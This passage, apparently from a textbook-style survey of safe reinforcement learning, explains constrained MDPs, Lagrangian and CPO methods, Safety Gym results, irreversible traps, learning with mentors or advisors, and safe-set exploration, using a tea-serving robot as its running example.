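These limits are related but not interchangeable. The probability of entering an unsafe state at least once is never higher than the expected number of unsafe steps. Limiting the expected number to 0.01 per run therefore guarantees at most a 1% chance of a violation. This is stricter than necessary, because a robot that spends ten steps in unsafe states on 1% of its runs, and none on the rest, meets the 1% limit but averages 0.1 unsafe steps per run, ten times the limit on expected steps.

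A brief test can miss a rare accident, as with the short record at BMW's plant. Someone who watches 100 runs of B has about a 90% chance of seeing no accidents, and B would then look safer than A.

### Safety after learning and safety during learning

A constraint on the final policy leaves out everything that happened during training. Suppose a robot causes a cost of 100 in each of its first 50 episodes and none afterwards. Its final policy satisfies any budget, but the robot has already caused a total cost of 5,000. Safe exploration requires the policy π_n used in every learning episode to satisfy the constraint:

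E_π_n[*C*] ≤ *d* for *n* = 1, 2, …, *N*

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) allow a learner to earn less than the best possible reward while it learns, but require it to stay safe in all *N* episodes, which is much harder to achieve. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that many CMDP algorithms ensure safety only once they have converged, and that nobody can certify any policy as safe without some prior knowledge of how the world responds to the robot's actions.

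A constraint that holds in every episode may still limit only the average cost. Robot B has an expected cost of 1 per episode, so with a budget of 1 it satisfies the constraint in every episode. Over 1,000 episodes, it would still be expected to scald someone once. A stricter version requires the limit to hold with probability 1, both during training and afterwards. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) discusses several problems of this kind and notes that researchers have used limits that apply at every step for planetary exploration and healthcare, where a single mistake can be disastrous.

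### Lagrangian methods put a price on cost

*Lagrangian methods* are the simplest common way to solve a CMDP. They replace the fixed penalty with one that changes during training. The learner maximises

E_π[*R*] − λ(E_π[*C*] − *d*)

where λ, the *multiplier*, is how much reward one unit of cost cancels out. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of constraint violation. Training repeats these steps:

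1. The robot carries out several runs with its current policy, and the learning program averages their cost.
2. The program adds *k* × (average cost − *d*) to λ, where *k* sets how fast the price changes. If the result is negative, it sets λ to 0.
3. The program adjusts the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.

Suppose the budget is 25, *k* is 0.01 and λ starts at 0. The robot's fastest route costs 75 per run, and a slower route costs 5. The slower route becomes the better choice once λ reaches 2. Each round on the fast route adds 0.5 to λ, so the robot goes over budget for four rounds before it switches. On the slow route, λ falls by 0.2 per round, so it soon drops below 2 and the robot goes back to the fast route. In the long run, the robot takes the fast route in two rounds out of seven. Its average cost over all rounds is 25, even though each run on the fast route costs three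 times the budget.

Real policies usually change more gradually, but they show the same pattern. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) found that the constrained quantity oscillated or overshot its limit in most of its simulated tasks. The penalty weight depends on the sum of past violations, so it lags behind the robot's current behaviour. Proofs that these methods eventually find a good policy that satisfies the constraints have also relied on changing the penalty weight more slowly than the policy, which can allow many violations before the penalty takes full effect.

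Starting with a high penalty does not solve the problem. When Achiam and colleagues started the penalty weight λ at 1,000 in two simple tasks, the robots kept to the constraint, but the high penalty could substantially reduce their reward. The penalty also falls while the robot behaves safely, so it may be too low again if the robot then discovers a dangerous new skill that earns high reward. In one task with a four-legged robot, the amount of unsafe behavior stayed near the limit until about the 350th training round, when the robot learned to run.

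Stooke and colleagues greatly reduced the oscillations with a method from industrial control. Their *PID* method sets the penalty weight using the current excess cost, the latest rise in cost and the accumulated excess. The current excess makes the weight respond quickly, and the latest rise can increase it before the robot reaches the limit. But the improvement may not carry over to every setting. *Saute RL* (2022) tuned the PID method extensively and saw no significant difference from an ordinary Lagrangian method.

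Oscillation remains a problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a broadly recognised challenge and explains that it gets worse when a neural network learns a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes another controller that reduces it, but all the tests were in simulation.

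### Constrained policy optimization checks each update

*Constrained policy optimization* (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues introduced, tries to keep every policy within budget by predicting the cost of a change before making it. Each update goes as follows:

1. The robot runs its current policy and records what happens.
2. The program uses these records to estimate how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost.
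3. It looks for the change that adds the most reward while keeping the predicted cost within budget. The new policy must also stay inside a *trust region*, which means that its choices of action cannot differ too much from the old policy's.
4. If the proposed change fails a check against the recorded data, the program tries smaller and smaller versions of it.
5. If no allowed change would satisfy the budget, the program makes a recovery update that only reduces cost.

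CPO works out its multiplier afresh for every update, so it avoids the lag of a price built up from past violations. However, its predictions come from states that the *old* policy visited. A small change near a doorway could send the robot into a room where it has no data. Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far the cost can then exceed the budget:

E[*C*] ≤ *d* + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here *C* is the discounted cost, γ is the discount factor and δ is the size of the trust region. ε is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, from using the new policy to choose one action and then following the old policy. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the proof allows the policy to exceed its budget by 140. But if each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never be more than 100, so here the proof doesn't rule out any possible cost. The researchers derived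 a stricter update that does guarantee the constraint, but its steps could be too small to be practical. They therefore recommended a safety margin, and in their experiments they added to the cost the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

Newer methods still need a margin. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) extends another update rule to handle limits on the probability of a collision as well as on average cost. It proves that if the first policy is safe, any later violation is very likely to stay within a bound that depends on the bias in the learner's estimates and on sampling error. More runs reduce the sampling error, but to estimate a collision probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence across 100 updates, the learner would need about 180,000 runs before each update. It would also need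 to estimate how the probability changes with the policy, and the number of runs for that grows with the number of adjustable settings in the policy.

A robot in a flat could not make that many attempts. Mestres and colleagues trained their policies in simulation, then ran them without further training on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. The drone flew between waypoints without colliding. This is encouraging evidence that such policies can work on real machines, but the experiments did not meet all the assumptions of the proof, and the robots did not explore in the real world.

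### Violations in Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues created *Safety Gym* to compare methods on the same tasks. It contains 18 simulated environments with safety constraints, where a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The robot is either four-legged or a simpler one that slides or rolls on wheels. The obstacles include fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins, and their layout changes every episode. In the main tests, the limit was 25 unsafe steps in 1,000.

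The table shows average results relative to PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignored the costs. TRPO is a similar algorithm. The Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO add a penalty for costs and adjust its size during training.

| Method | Reward at the end | Cost above budget at the end | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
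| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO earned far more reward than the Lagrangian methods but removed only about 40% of the excess cost. This contradicted earlier experiments by Achiam, a coauthor of both studies, in which CPO generally enforced constraints better than a Lagrangian method. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's failures to approximation errors in harder environments. CPO was probably also at some disadvantage because they left out the learned danger prediction that had served as a safety margin in the earlier experiments.

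The Lagrangian methods' low violations also need to be considered alongside the reward they earned, because a robot that does nothing useful can easily stay out of danger. With the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned close to none of the reward that unconstrained PPO earned, and TRPO-Lagrangian earned about 5%.

Ray and colleagues recommend measuring safety during learning by the *cost rate*, which is the total cost divided by the number of training steps. It counts every unsafe step, including those within budget. But they acknowledge that it can hide oscillations. A robot that alternates between costs of 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as one that always costs 25, even though the first robot exceeds the budget half the time. Stooke and colleagues instead add up only the cost above budget at each update, so safer periods cannot offset violations.

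The average can also hide the worst runs, as it did with robots A and B. *Saute RL* gives these costs for a simulated car during training:

| Method | Average cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Lagrangian with a CVaR constraint | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The PID method reduced the average cost by almost a third, but its 99th percentile was higher than with no constraint. The CVaR method resembled robot B, with an average cost of about 1, no cost in at least 90% of runs, and a few high-cost failures. Sauté, the researchers' own method, did best. Its average cost was 0.22, but at most 1% of its runs had any cost, so those runs must have averaged at least 22.

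More recent experiments have had much better results. Wendl and colleagues compared the largest costs that several methods incurred during training on five simulated tasks, where the robot's movements differed from those it had first trained on. Only their method stayed within the cost budget on every task. It also kept a real remote-controlled race car within budget while the car learned to get past three tyres. But the method relies on a cautious policy that is already safe, and it guarantees that the expected cost stays within budget, not that the cost of every run does.

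### Why learners underestimate cost

A learner can also exceed its budget because it underestimates the cost of dangerous actions. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the future costs that learners predicted with the true costs, calculated by averaging 1,000 episodes under the same policy. Both CPO and the PID Lagrangian method consistently and significantly underestimated cost during training.

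The error comes from choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and the learner's estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 12, so it is correct on average. If the learner picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate is 8 three times out of four and averages only 9. With ten such actions, the average falls to almost exactly 8. The learner then uses these low figures to estimate the cost of earlier actions, so those estimates are too low as well.

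This error is especially dangerous when a risky action also earns a lot of reward. The learner estimates that the action fits within its budget, takes it more often, and exceeds the budget. Law's risk score and the CVaR constraint would both be less reliable if they used cost estimates with this error.

Gao and colleagues' remedy, called MICE, stores unsafe states that the robot has visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them, adjusting that cost as the estimates improve. In simulated navigation tasks, MICE significantly reduced violations while keeping reward similar to or better than that of other methods. In four running tasks with speed limits, it kept the average cost within budget throughout training.

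Adding a constant to the estimated cost worked less well, and a constant of 5 caused more violations than a constant of 3. Estimates have to be higher in the right places, but MICE learns where those are by visiting unsafe states, unless someone supplies earlier examples. The simulator also reported every cost accurately, and Gao and colleagues warn that real costs may be noisy. A tea robot, for instance, might not be able to tell whether it has hurt the woman or only startled her.

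### Harms that nobody listed

All these methods depend on somebody writing the cost function. Some Safety Gym tasks show what happens when it omits a harm. In the easier version of the goal task, there is a vase in the robot's surroundings, but the cost function doesn't penalize hitting it. A robot that knocks the vase aside can therefore have a perfect safety score. If going around the vase takes longer, the robot may learn to hit it, because reaching its goal sooner earns more reward.

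The tea robot's designers might include scalds and collisions in its cost function but forget that the woman needs a clear path to the bathroom. The robot could then save time by waiting in the hallway, and she could fall while trying to get past it. The robot would still have stayed within its safety budget on every run. Estimating the cost more accurately would not help, because the designers' function assigns zero cost to blocking her path.

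A cost function can include every harm and still weight them wrongly. If every unsafe event has a cost of 1, bumping a table counts as much as bumping a person. If all harms share one budget, a robot that spills less can collide with people more often and still stay within the budget. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) lets designers set separate costs and budgets, but they still have to decide how much of each harm is acceptable.

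Critics object that designers who use constraints must still specify what people want, only in the cost function instead of the reward function. Ray and colleagues reply that robots could learn cost functions from human judgements, and that a rule against hitting people should apply whatever task the robot is doing. This is a good reason to keep safety separate from reward, but human judgements help much less with harms that people have not yet recognised, because the people judging the robot would not know to object to them.

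## Irreversible mistakes and what no learner can find out safely alone

Some mistakes do not fit a safety budget, which treats harm as something that builds up for a while and then stops. A robot that walks off a landing and is damaged beyond repair cannot learn from the fall, and restarting a robot's program does not mend an old woman's broken hip. A *trap* is a situation from which the robot can never return to its earlier state. The harm from entering a trap once can outweigh the benefits of a lifetime of good behaviour.

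### Why most learning theory assumes there are no traps

An environment has no traps if it is *ergodic*, meaning that the robot can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, informally describe such an environment as a world where any mistake can eventually be forgiven. A robot helicopter's environment is not ergodic, because the helicopter cannot recover on its own after a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems.

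Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) use the word differently in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*. They call a stream of rewards ergodic if the average over one robot's very long life equals the average over many robots at a single moment. In their example of a non-ergodic stream, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but runs through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance on each trip that somebody destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually. The average per trip is misleading because it assumes that the robot is still working at the start of every trip. Without that assumption, the safe route has the higher expected total over 23 or more trips.

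Theorists usually judge a learner by its *learning regret*, the reward it loses during learning compared with a reference policy. They want regret to be *sublinear*, which means that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as the robot's working life gets longer. For example, a learner that loses 100 points in 10,000 steps and 1,000 points in a million has cut its average loss from 0.01 to 0.001 points per step. A trap prevents this, because if the robot lies at the foot of the stairs earning 0 when it could have earned 1 point per step, its regret grows by 1 at every step from then on.

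Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, identifies two common ways around the problem. Some theorists assume that the environment has no traps. Others return the robot to its starting state after every episode, which is easy in a simulator. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious way, which is to compare the robot only with what the reference policy could achieve from the robot's present position. The robot at the foot of the stairs gets a perfect score by this measure, since no policy could earn anything from there. According to Kosoy, algorithms with low regret in this sense across a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

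### Heaven or Hell

Suppose a robot faces two identical doors on its first day. One leads to a workshop where it could earn 1 point per time step forever. The other opens onto an empty lift shaft, where it would earn 0 forever. Plaut and colleagues call this the *Heaven or Hell* problem.

No learning method can solve this problem. The robot chooses the left door with some probability *p*, which must be the same whether the workshop is on the left or the right, because the robot has no evidence either way. Over *T* steps, its expected regret is (1 − *p*)(*T* − 1) if the workshop is on the left and *p*(*T* − 1) if it is on the right. At least one of these is (*T* − 1)/2 or more, so for every rule there is a building in which regret grows in proportion to time. Faster computers would not help, because the robot gets the information it needs only after it has gone through a door.

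A robot that stayed in the corridor would be safe, but it could earn only 0.3 points per step, 0.7 less than a policy that uses the workshop. A robot that knows one of its options is harmless can therefore guarantee safety, but it cannot also guarantee a high reward.

Real doors are rarely identical. A camera might show that one opening is dark, and dark openings are more often drops than workshops. But this helps only if the robot already knows what darkness suggests, which it cannot safely learn by falling.

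### Why a thorough explorer ends up destroyed or incapacitated

In the Heaven or Hell problem, the robot has an even chance of choosing correctly. Learners that explore enough to guarantee they will eventually behave well can face worse odds. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that, under an assumption about the environment, such a learner will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

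Their theorem starts from a demand on the learner. Let *V*\* be the most future reward that any policy could collect from the robot's present situation, and let *V*^π be what the robot's own policy will collect, with both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The learner is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if

*V*\* − *V*^π → 0 with probability 1

in every computable environment, meaning every world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. This is the forgiving standard again, because it measures the robot from wherever it has ended up. It asks for much less than sublinear regret against a policy that never fell.

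The other premise, which Cohen and colleagues call *No Heaven*, is that no sequence of actions in the actual environment brings the robot ever closer to the maximum possible reward for the rest of its life.

These two premises imply that the robot must try everything infinitely often. Suppose there is a red button on the wall, and a second world matches the real one until the robot has pressed the button 1,000 times, then gives the maximum reward for ever. A program could simulate that world, so the demand on the learner covers it. If the robot presses the button 999 times and never again, its experience is the same in both worlds, so it behaves the same in both. In the second world it stays one press away from the maximum reward for ever and, by No Heaven, gets clearly less than that. The gap between *V*\* and *V*^π never closes there, which contradicts the demand. The argument works for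 any number of presses. It also works for any longer sequence of actions that a program could specify, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

Suppose some sequence of actions would destroy the robot with probability at least ε each time, and the opportunity to carry it out keeps coming back. The robot will then carry it out again and again. Its chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − ε)^*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows. If ε is one in a thousand, the robot has at most a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and less than a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

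By the theorem, then, with probability 1 the event either happens or becomes *inaccessible*, meaning that the robot no longer gets recognisable opportunities with even an ε chance of bringing it about. When the event is the robot's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, on the grounds that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer destroy itself. The same reasoning applies to any other event, such as the robot scalding the woman in the flat.

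A similar theorem covers learners that only have to become optimal on average over time, including a version of Thompson sampling adapted to general environments.

### How much of this applies to a tea robot

The argument depends on requiring the robot to become optimal in *every* computable world, which no manufacturer needs. The proof assumes the robot will take seriously a world in which the thousandth press of a button, or the thousandth step off a landing, brings perfect happiness. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would make it possible to fly, and was bothered by never being able to find out, but most people are content not to know. If designers rule out worlds where falling is rewarded, the proof no longer forces the robot to keep falling, but they can rule them out only because they already know something about falls.

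The No Heaven assumption is easier to accept, because a robot that occasionally spills a cup and spends time charging is not close to the maximum reward. If its designers gave it the maximum reward forever, and it could recognise this, it could stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues liken to freezing its policy. They add that existing asymptotically optimal learners would keep trying everything even then.

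The theorem also puts no limit on how long the robot's destruction can take. Suppose the robot makes its dangerous trials on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each with a one in a thousand chance of destroying it. If it kept going forever, it would make infinitely many trials and eventually be destroyed. But it will make only eleven in its first three years, and it has about a 99% chance of surviving them. A company that scraps its robots after five years might never lose one this way.

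The second outcome, incapacitation, is not always bad. Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. When a robot has one narrow job, engineers deliberately try to make destruction inaccessible, for example by bolting an arm to a bench or fencing off a stairwell. The theorem is much more worrying for a general-purpose robot that people want to send anywhere. For simpler machines, it mainly shows that it is dangerous to require a robot to eventually learn the best behaviour whatever the world is like.

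A learner can give up that aim. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent, one that assigns probabilities to hypotheses and maximises expected reward, with two actions. The safe action always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, although the agent gives a probability of one half to the possibility that it never pays at all. The discount factor is 0.9. At the start, the agent thinks there is a 25% chance that the risky action already pays, so trying it once is worth

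0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

which beats 0.5. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never pay. One more trial is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops for good. If the action in fact starts paying at step 150, the agent will never know.

This agent stops exploring because the possible gain no longer seems worth the loss, which here is only one reward. If a failed trial led into a trap, even the first trial would be worth just 0.25, and the agent would never make it. That is sensible, but the protection is only as good as the agent's initial beliefs. An agent that started with a 60% belief that the risky action pays would try it and, if the trial failed, be trapped.

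### Recoverable mistakes, prior knowledge or help

Plaut and colleagues group the ways around Heaven or Hell by whether they assume that every mistake is recoverable, that the learner has enough prior knowledge, or that it can get outside help. Resets and other devices that theorists use to avoid traps belong to the first group. They suit a simulated robot, and perhaps a light one learning to walk on a padded floor, but not one carrying boiling tea.

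Designers may know in advance exactly which states are unsafe, or may supply one policy that they know to be safe. Moldovan and Abbeel instead use prior beliefs about how the world responds to actions. Their robot may explore only if it could return home with at least a chosen probability δ whenever someone recalls it. For the helicopter, this means being able to land safely whenever the experiment ends.

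This rule can't be reduced to a list of safe places. If a passage has a 10% chance of damaging the robot on each trip, the robot has a 90% chance of getting home after one trip but only 35% after ten, so the same action can belong to a safe policy and an unsafe one. Being certain that a way back exists is also not enough. Suppose the robot knows that one of two exits leads home and the other is fatal, but doesn't know which is which. It still has only an even chance of getting home.

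Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any policy meets their condition is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They therefore impose a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, though it forbids some exploration that would have been safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) also requires a way back and adds a set of starting points known to be safe.

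If nobody can supply such knowledge in advance, the robot can learn it along the way from a *mentor*, a person or trusted program that it can ask what to do.

### Mentee lets the mentor do the exploring

Cohen and colleagues followed their theorem with a learner called *Mentee*, which never explores by itself. It has a set of hypotheses about the world and another about how the mentor behaves. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest expected reward. At other times, it hands control to the mentor so that it can learn by observing.

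The difficult part is deciding when to ask. Mentee estimates the information gain it could expect if the mentor took over for *m* steps. It then asks with probability

β = Σ_*m* Σ_*k* 1/(*m*²(*m* + 1)) × min{1, η*V*_*m*,*k* / *m*}

where *V*_*m*,*k* is the information it expected, *k* steps ago, to gain from *m* steps of the mentor's control, *k* runs from 0 to *m* − 1, and η sets how readily it asks. The fractions add up to 1, so β never exceeds 1. Including recent estimates as well as the current one makes it possible for the mentor to keep control for several steps in a row, which matters if the useful lesson takes several steps to show.

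Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues used this to prove that the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero and that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. Mentee can also do better than the mentor, because it can choose actions that the mentor would not.

That freedom leaves a gap in Mentee's safety, because Cohen and colleagues guarantee only that its *exploration* is as safe as the mentor. A learner that generalises badly could still enter a trap while doing what it believes is best. If the tea robot wrongly concludes that a glass table will bear its weight, it will lean on the table without asking anyone.

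An approximate version of Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers that often gave a reward of 1. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal learners, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps. At that rate, a robot that made one decision per second would ask for help about four times a minute.

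### Kosoy's delegation to a sane advisor

Kosoy obtained a stronger guarantee for a simpler world, with a limited number of states, actions and hypotheses. The robot can act for itself or *delegate*, in which case an advisor acts and the robot observes the action and its result.

The advisor has to be what Kosoy calls *sane*. It must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must have more than some small probability of taking the best action. So the advisor may be slow and clumsy, as long as it is never fatally wrong and sometimes gets things exactly right. The algorithm works as follows:

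1. At the start of each interval, the program uses Thompson sampling to draw a hypothesis about the world, and finds the best policy under it.
2. Before each action, it consults all the hypotheses that are still in play. Each of them includes a description of how the advisor behaves. If every one of them allows that the advisor might take this action in this state, the program treats the action as safe, because a sane advisor never enters a trap.
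3. If even one hypothesis rules that out, the robot delegates.
4. The program updates the probabilities and discards any hypothesis that has become too improbable.

A robot using ordinary Thompson sampling would step off the ledge whenever it sampled the hypothesis that there was a hidden platform. The robot here would first need to be confident that its advisor might step off too.

Kosoy proved that regret grows no faster than the ¾ power of the planning horizon, and that the number of delegations grows roughly as its ¼ power. If the robot plans sixteen times further ahead, the limit on its total regret rises eightfold and the number of delegations about doubles. The robot can also eventually perform nearly optimally with a mediocre advisor, which is more than Cohen and colleagues promise for Mentee.

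The regret limit holds only if the true world is among the hypotheses. It also rises at least as fast as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so a hundred times as many hypotheses make it at least a thousand times higher. A list of hypotheses that covered every flat, cup and resident would be far too long.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A real robot never sees exactly the same state twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, dealt with this by letting the robot apply the mentor's advice to similar states. Their robot aims only to avoid catastrophe about as well as the mentor does. Its score at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and its overall score is the product of these probabilities.

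Sublinear regret is not enough to prevent catastrophe. Suppose a robot with a working life of *T* steps runs an extra risk of catastrophe of 1/√*T* at each step. As *T* grows, the average risk per step shrinks towards zero, but the total grows. Over a working life of 10,000 steps, the risk is 1% per step, and the robot is practically certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total extra risk to go to zero as *T* grows.

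Their key assumption is *local generalization*. Let μ(*x*, *a*) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the robot takes action *a* in state *x*, and let π(*x*) be what the mentor would do there. For any other state *x*′,

|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′)

Applying the mentor's answer about one cup to a slightly different cup adds only a slight risk. *L* limits how quickly the risk rises as the cups become less alike.

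Even with this assumption, help is not always enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, any learner that asks for help ever more rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof divides the possible states into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so asking about one section doesn't help the robot in any other. For example, if the robot takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions, with 30,000 sections, *L* = 1 and states spread evenly, it has to guess in at least 29,000 sections and will be wrong in about half of them. Local generalization keeps each error tiny, but together the errors reduce the robot's chance of survival to about 2%, whereas the mentor would have been certain to survive.

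The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a family simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. The robot keeps a weighted list of policies the mentor might be following. It asks the mentor at random times and lowers the weight of the policies that predicted the wrong answer. At each step it uses the list to propose an action, then looks for the most similar past state in which the mentor chose that action. If that state is too different from the current one, the robot asks the mentor; otherwise it takes the action. The list keeps mistakes rare and the distance check limits the harm from each one, so both the total extra risk and the rate of asking fall to zero.

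A robot could avoid catastrophe by standing still and doing nothing useful. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extended the result to earning reward in a world with traps. It compares the robot with a mentor who starts in the same place but acts separately, so a robot that falls down the lift shaft while its mentor goes to the workshop loses reward relative to the mentor at every later step. The paper proves that the same kind of algorithm achieves sublinear regret with a sublinear number of questions. Previous guarantees of this sort had covered only a finite number of states.

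Both quantities grow roughly as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. This is very slow progress unless *n* is small. Leaving out constants and slower-growing factors, the formula gives:

| Dimensions | Questions as a share of the first million steps | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

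A humanoid has dozens of joints, plus all the pixels in its cameras. These are upper limits from a proof, and a real robot might need far fewer questions, especially if it started with recorded data, as Plaut and colleagues suggest. But they say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

The other weak point is how the robot judges similarity. A cup of boiling tea and a cup of lukewarm tea can look identical to a camera but need very different handling, so local generalization fails for a robot that judges by appearance, although it might hold for one with a temperature sensor. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good description of the state would place the two cups far apart, and that the robot only has to measure distances between states correctly. They concede that this amounts to perfect detection of unfamiliar situations, which is a major open problem.

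### The mentor has to be good, and quick

Under all these guarantees, the robot inherits the mentor's faults. If the mentor would eventually scald somebody, a robot that matches the mentor may too. Plaut and colleagues say that dangerous applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor is available.

A good mentor doesn't need to be able to explain the dangers. Cohen and colleagues note that if mentors could recognise every risky action in time, it would be better to let the robot act and have mentors block the bad actions, since that interferes less. They chose to let the mentor act instead because people avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions simply by never thinking of them. For example, a nurse watching a robot stack hot cups on a sleeping patient might not recognise the danger in time to stop it,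 but a nurse acting in the robot's place would not start stacking them there.

In the theory, time also stops while the robot waits for an answer. That is a reasonable simplification when the robot has paused in front of an unfamiliar kettle, but not when it has started to topple towards the woman's chair. The remote experts whom 1X customers can book for difficult chores can help with the kettle, but they are unlikely to stop the fall over a video link. When a danger develops quickly, the robot has to recognise in advance which states would leave no time to ask, and ask before it enters one.

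### Learning with no mentor and a safe way to do nothing

Mentors may also be too expensive for every robot to have one. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, asked what a robot can still learn without a mentor if it can always safely decline to act.

At each step the robot sees a situation and either *abstains*, for a reward of 0, or *commits* to a policy it already has. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The policy is known to work in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance between situations. The farther a situation is from the familiar one, the lower the reward for committing could be.

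Liaw and Plaut proved that a robot that always commits on its first step, as many standard algorithms do, can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. They also proved that caution has limits. If every situation lies at a distance *T* from the familiar one, where *T* is the number of steps, committing might earn 1 every time or lose about *LT* at once. A single trial could lose as much as the robot would forgo by abstaining for its whole lifetime, so it cannot safely find out which is true by trying.

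Between these extremes, the paper's algorithm draws a boundary at a distance of ln *T* and always abstains beyond it. Inside, it divides situations into small groups and commits in each group until it has enough evidence that committing there does harm. Its caution therefore comes entirely from where the boundary is. For a million steps, the boundary is at a distance of about 14. A single mistake there could lose around 14*L*, which is recoverable over that many steps. Regret is sublinear for any fixed distribution of situations, although with many dimensions it again falls very slowly as a share of the total.

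The robot needs to know *L* in advance, and situations have to arrive independently of one another and of what the robot does. Liaw and Plaut also acknowledge that their model contains no true traps, because in it a long enough life can make up for any single loss. The model therefore doesn't cover losses that nothing can make up for, such as a death.

Above all, doing nothing has to be safe. Doing nothing is usually safe for a robot deciding whether to pick up a cup. But if the robot is already holding boiling tea over someone's lap, or has one foot in the air on the stairs, stopping can also cause harm, and somebody has to know beforehand what will happen if it stops.

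## Exploring outward from behaviour known to be safe

A robot can explore without a mentor if someone can give it at least one behaviour already known to be safe. It tries something slightly different, uses the result to work out what else is safe, and goes a little further next time. The *safe set* is everything that can be certified as safe from current knowledge, whether settings, places or whole policies. The robot picks its trials only from this set, using some to find the best behaviour in it and others to expand it.

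The set of behaviours known to be safe can grow only if the robot can learn from a trial about behaviour it hasn't tried. This requires that similar behaviours have similar results, and that somebody can say how similar the results will be.

### A prediction with an error band

Suppose engineers want to tune the arm that carries the tea. Its *gain* sets how strongly the arm corrects errors in the cup's position. With a low gain the cup tilts, and with a high gain the arm shakes. After each test the robot records a *safety margin*, which is how close, in centimetres, the tea came to the rim. A negative margin means a spill.

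A *Gaussian process* uses a few such measurements to predict the result at every other gain, with an error band around each prediction. The band is narrow near a measurement and widens further away. How fast it widens depends on the *kernel*, a formula the designers choose to describe how quickly results become less similar as the gains get further apart.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used a common kernel in which the correlation between the results at two settings is

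ρ = (1 + √3*r*) e^(−√3*r*)

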